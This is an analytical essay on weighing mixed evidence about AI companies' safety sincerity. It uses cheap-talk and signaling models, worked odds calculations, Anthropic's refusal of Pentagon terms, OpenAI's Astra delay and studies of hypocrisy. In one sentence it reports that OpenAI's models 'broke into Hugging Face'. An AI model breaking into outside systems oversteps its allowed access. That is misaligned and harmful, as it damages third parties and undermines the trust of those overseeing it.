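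| Its benefits outweigh its effect on the race | Have outsiders estimate how much it speeds up rivals, and slow down above a stated limit | It passes the limit and does not slow down |

Estimates of a company's lead or its effect on rivals will be rough, and a company could choose easy limits. So it should publish the limits before it knows the estimates, and let someone who owns none of its shares decide whether it has passed them. Amodei warns that some kinds of coordination between companies are legally difficult without government support. That may complicate a joint pause, but a company doesn't need anyone's permission to publish a list of the safeguards it expects rivals to copy.

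## Weighing mixed evidence and reaching a judgment

An AI company's record usually contains evidence on both sides. Within a year, a company may publish a safety framework, refuse a lucrative demand and drop an important promise. To judge the company overall, one first has to decide how much weight to give each action, and economists have useful tools for that.

### When talk carries information

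Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker gives up nothing by making it and nobody can enforce it. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) gives the example of Sally, a job applicant whose ability the employer cannot see. If she would enjoy a demanding job only when she had the ability to do it, she has no reason to lie, and the employer can ask her. But if the demanding job pays better and nobody can monitor her work, she will claim high ability whether or not she has it, and the employer learns nothing from her answer.

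An AI company wants customers to believe it is careful whether or not it is, so it has a reason to tell them so either way. It has more reason to be truthful when it warns another developer about a flaw that attackers could use against both of them.

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) studies speakers who want to exaggerate, but only somewhat. Suppose a company's carefulness can be anything from 0 to 100, with every level equally likely, and the company wants outsiders to think it is 10 points more careful than it is. Outsiders cannot trust an exact figure, because the company would inflate it. If the harm from a wrong estimate grows with the square of the error, the company can credibly convey only whether its carefulness is below or above 30. Outsiders who hear "below" estimate 15, the middle of that range, and those who hear "above" estimate 65. A company at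 20 would like them to think 30, which is closer to 15 than to 65, so it truthfully says "below". If the company wants to look at least 25 points more careful than it is, nothing it says about its carefulness is credible.

This reasoning applies to claims that nobody can check. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats pure cheap talk and fully verifiable disclosure as two ends of a continuum. A values page is close to cheap talk, and a prospectus is closer to verifiable disclosure. A good record also makes talk more believable, according to the summary of earlier research in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026).

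Farrell and Rabin suggest starting from the ordinary meaning of a statement and then asking, "Why would she want me to think that?" An entry on *Cheap Talk* in *The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics* adds some remedies, including asking other experts and writing a contract. A large customer could write a contract that makes a promised safety test a condition of its purchase.

### When actions carry information

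*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) shows how an action can reveal information that words can't. In its example, some workers produce 1 unit of value and others produce 2. A unit of education costs each less productive worker 1 and each more productive worker 0.5. Suppose an employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. Less productive workers would keep only 0.5 after paying for the education, so they skip it and earn 1. More productive workers would keep 1.25, so they get it. The employer can then tell the two groups apart, even though the education taught them nothing useful. If the requirement were only 0.8 units, both groups would meet it and the employer would learn nothing.

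An expensive act is informative only if it is a greater burden for the kind of company one is trying to rule out. Two rich developers can equally well afford to give $20 million to safety research, so the gift is weak evidence of which is more careful. Letting independent evaluators publish whatever they find does more harm to a careless company, because they will find more problems there. An act is therefore weak evidence of sincerity if an insincere company would also have done it. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) also considers how hard it would be to signal an act without carrying it out. An announced pause, for example, is fairly easy to fake.

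CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, described four ways an AI developer or government can make a signal costly:

| Kind of cost | When the sender pays | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | If it breaks a public commitment | A promise to test models |
| Sunk costs | At the start | Building a test facility |
| Installment costs | Over time | Continuing outside verification |
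| Reducible costs | At the start, but it may recover them | Making models easier to interpret |

Reducible costs are the weakest evidence of sincerity if the company expects to recover the money, because an insincere company would make the same investment.

### An illustration with odds

Suppose someone wants to know whether a company prioritizes safety over speed when the two conflict, and starts with odds of 1 to 1. For each piece of evidence, they estimate how likely it would be if the company prioritizes safety, and divide that by how likely it would be if the company prioritizes speed.

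| Evidence | If safety wins | If speed wins | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published a safety framework | 96% | 80% | 1.2 |
| Refused a demand at great cost | 30% | 10% | 3 |
| Withdrew a promise | 20% | 40% | 0.5 |

Multiplying the starting odds by the three factors gives 1 × 1.2 × 3 × 0.5, or 1.8 to 1. Dividing 1.8 by 2.8 converts these odds to a probability of 64%.

Suppose the refusal also brought good publicity, and the company expected this. More insincere companies would then have refused too, perhaps 20% of them. The factor for the refusal drops from 3 to 1.5, the odds become 0.9 to 1, and the probability falls to 47%. The framework has little effect on the estimate. If a law requires every large developer to publish one, its factor is close to 1, and the original 64% becomes 60%.

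People could disagree about whether Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms cost it money overall. *Anthropic's Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Claude reached first place in Apple's App Store within days, and that daily sign-ups had quadrupled since the start of the year. Some of that growth probably came from Anthropic's Super Bowl commercials, because Claude had been in the top ten since they aired. However, the contract was worth up to $200 million, and the penalties threatened billions in other revenue.

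Anthropic knew when it refused that Defense Secretary Hegseth had threatened to end the contract and label the company a security risk, but it could hardly have counted on a record number of downloads. A factor closer to 3 than to 1.5 therefore seems reasonable, though someone who thinks Anthropic expected Hegseth to back down would choose a lower one.

Court rulings on the penalties should not affect the factor, because the judges are deciding whether the government acted lawfully, not why Anthropic refused. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that judges upheld one of the two designations by 2–1 in September, a month after another judge had struck down the other. In November, Morse wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the full appeals court would probably rehear the case.

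### Why the numbers are judgments

Nobody has a sample of AI companies known to be sincere or insincere about safety, so nobody can measure how often each kind refuses a costly demand. In Spence's model of job-market signaling, employers eventually see how productive each worker is and correct their beliefs, but someone judging an AI company may never learn whether their estimate was right.

The starting odds are a judgment too. On the same evidence, a skeptic who starts at 1 to 3 ends at 38%, and an admirer who starts at 3 to 1 ends at 84%. Publishing the starting odds and factors is therefore better than publishing only the result, because readers can substitute their own. Two people can also write down their factors separately and compare them. If they differ only on the factor for the refusal, they know to investigate that next.

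### Counting one decision several times

Multiplying the factors is valid only if each one takes account of the evidence already counted. After refusing the Pentagon's terms, Anthropic sued the government and Dario Amodei defended the decision on television. If someone gave the lawsuit and the interview a factor of 3 each, as well as the refusal, the probability in the illustration would rise from 64% to 94%. But a company facing such penalties would probably sue and defend itself whether or not it cared about safety, so the factors for the lawsuit and the interview should be close to 1.

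Critics can make the same mistake. When Anthropic replaced its safety framework in February, it dropped its pause commitment, a promised safety case and its higher tiers of safeguards. These changes were parts of one revision, but counting them as three independent withdrawn promises, with a factor of 0.5 each, would cut the 64% to 31%. The simplest remedy is to group the evidence by the decision behind it and give each group one factor. Ten articles that quote the same former employee also belong in one group.

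### Writing the verdict

A single percentage is a poor verdict because a company can be strict about one kind of decision and lax about another. A useful verdict includes the type of decision, its date, the best rival explanation, and the evidence that would change the conclusion. When a company's conduct does not match its words, the rival explanation will often be that it lacked the capacity to follow through or honestly changed its mind.

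OpenAI's record contains a good example of mixed evidence. Its Superalignment team struggled to get computing power in 2023 and 2024, and in August 2026 the company slowed the release of its Astra model. A poor verdict on these facts would be:

> OpenAI starved its safety team of chips, so slowing Astra was just public relations.

A better one would be:

From July 2023 to May 2024, OpenAI probably gave other work priority over its Superalignment team when it allocated computing power. The best rival explanation is that every team was short of chips, and records of what each team asked for and received could change this finding. In August 2026, OpenAI accepted a delay in releasing Astra because it could not rule out a danger named in its safety framework. The best rival explanation is that it feared more bad publicity after its models broke into Hugging Face. If Astra launched without the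 safeguards that the framework then required, the delay would be much weaker evidence that OpenAI acts on its safety values.

The poor verdict uses one kind of decision to explain away a different kind made more than two years later. Concluding from the Astra slowdown that OpenAI now puts safety first would be just as poor. The better verdict is less quotable, but an employee or regulator can tell from it which records to request. It is also compatible with OpenAI's position that its computing pledge covered safety work across the company, because it concerns how one team fared, not whether OpenAI broke the pledge.

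### Trusting everything and trusting nothing

Farrell and Rabin reject both the view that cheap talk is worthless and the view that communication reliably leads to a good outcome. People judging AI companies make similar errors. Some treat a sincere-sounding speech as strong evidence, although an insincere chief executive could give the same speech.

Others treat everything a company does as public relations. They call it greedy when it releases a model and accuse it of advertising the model's power when it holds one back. In terms of the odds, they give every favorable act a factor of 1 but still count unfavorable acts against the company, so their opinion of it can only get worse. A good way to avoid this is to name in advance an act that would change one's mind, as Mowshowitz did when he promised to admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for long at significant cost.

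Sympathetic and hostile readings of the Pentagon refusal appeared within days. Amodei had argued that Anthropic's models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pentagon dispute bolsters Anthropic reputation but raises questions about AI readiness* (2026), Jennifer Huddleston of the libertarian Cato Institute praised the company for standing up for its ethics. Missy Cummings, a robotics professor and former Navy pilot, said Amodei "caused this mess" by exaggerating what AI could do. Cummings may be right about the earlier marketing, but a company can oversell its product and still sincerely refuse a dangerous use of it.

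### Why people judge hypocrites harshly

Hypocrisy makes the evidence harder to weigh because it provokes more anger than the underlying conduct does. In *Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?*, Jillian Jordan and three colleagues at Yale proposed that people dislike hypocrites for falsely signaling that they behave well. They found that condemning bad behavior is a more convincing way to look good than claiming outright to behave well. Participants also judged people more harshly for condemning something they secretly did than for lying directly about their own morality.

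The Association for Psychological Science's *We Dislike Hypocrites Because They Deceive Us* describes one of the studies, an online experiment with 619 participants. The results suggested that people dislike hypocrites for their deception rather than for inconsistency or weak self-control, which had also seemed plausible reasons. ZME Science (2017) quotes Jordan as saying that participants thought "honest hypocrites", who admitted doing what they condemned, were no worse than people who did the same thing and kept quiet. The participants judged individuals in short stories, so they might react differently to a company.

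If people do react to companies in the same way, a developer that criticizes reckless rivals while racing them will attract more anger than one that openly races for profit. This anger is useful because a company that expects it has a reason not to make false claims. *The function of hypocrisy norms* argues that objecting to hypocrisy helps keep moral signals reliable. But the anger reflects how deceived people feel, which can be very different from how much danger they are in.

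Judging companies by whether they keep their promises can reward those that promise nothing. Suppose one company promises eight weeks of safety testing before each launch and does five, while a competitor makes no promise and does one. Only the first has broken its word, so it gets the critical headlines, even though it tests its models for five times as long.

The remedy is to judge whether a company keeps its promises separately from how well it tests its models. The first company's next promise deserves less trust, and it should have to explain the missing three weeks. Its testing is still better than its competitor's, if each week of testing was of similar quality at both companies. A customer choosing between the two models today should care mostly about the testing, while a regulator deciding whether to accept a voluntary commitment should care more about the broken promise.

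Forgiving honest hypocrites is also risky. A company that openly admits it will no longer keep a promise deserves credit for telling people, but those people still lose the protection. If admissions reliably earn forgiveness, they also become easy to make, and a company that already plans to drop a safeguard has a strong reason to be frank about it.
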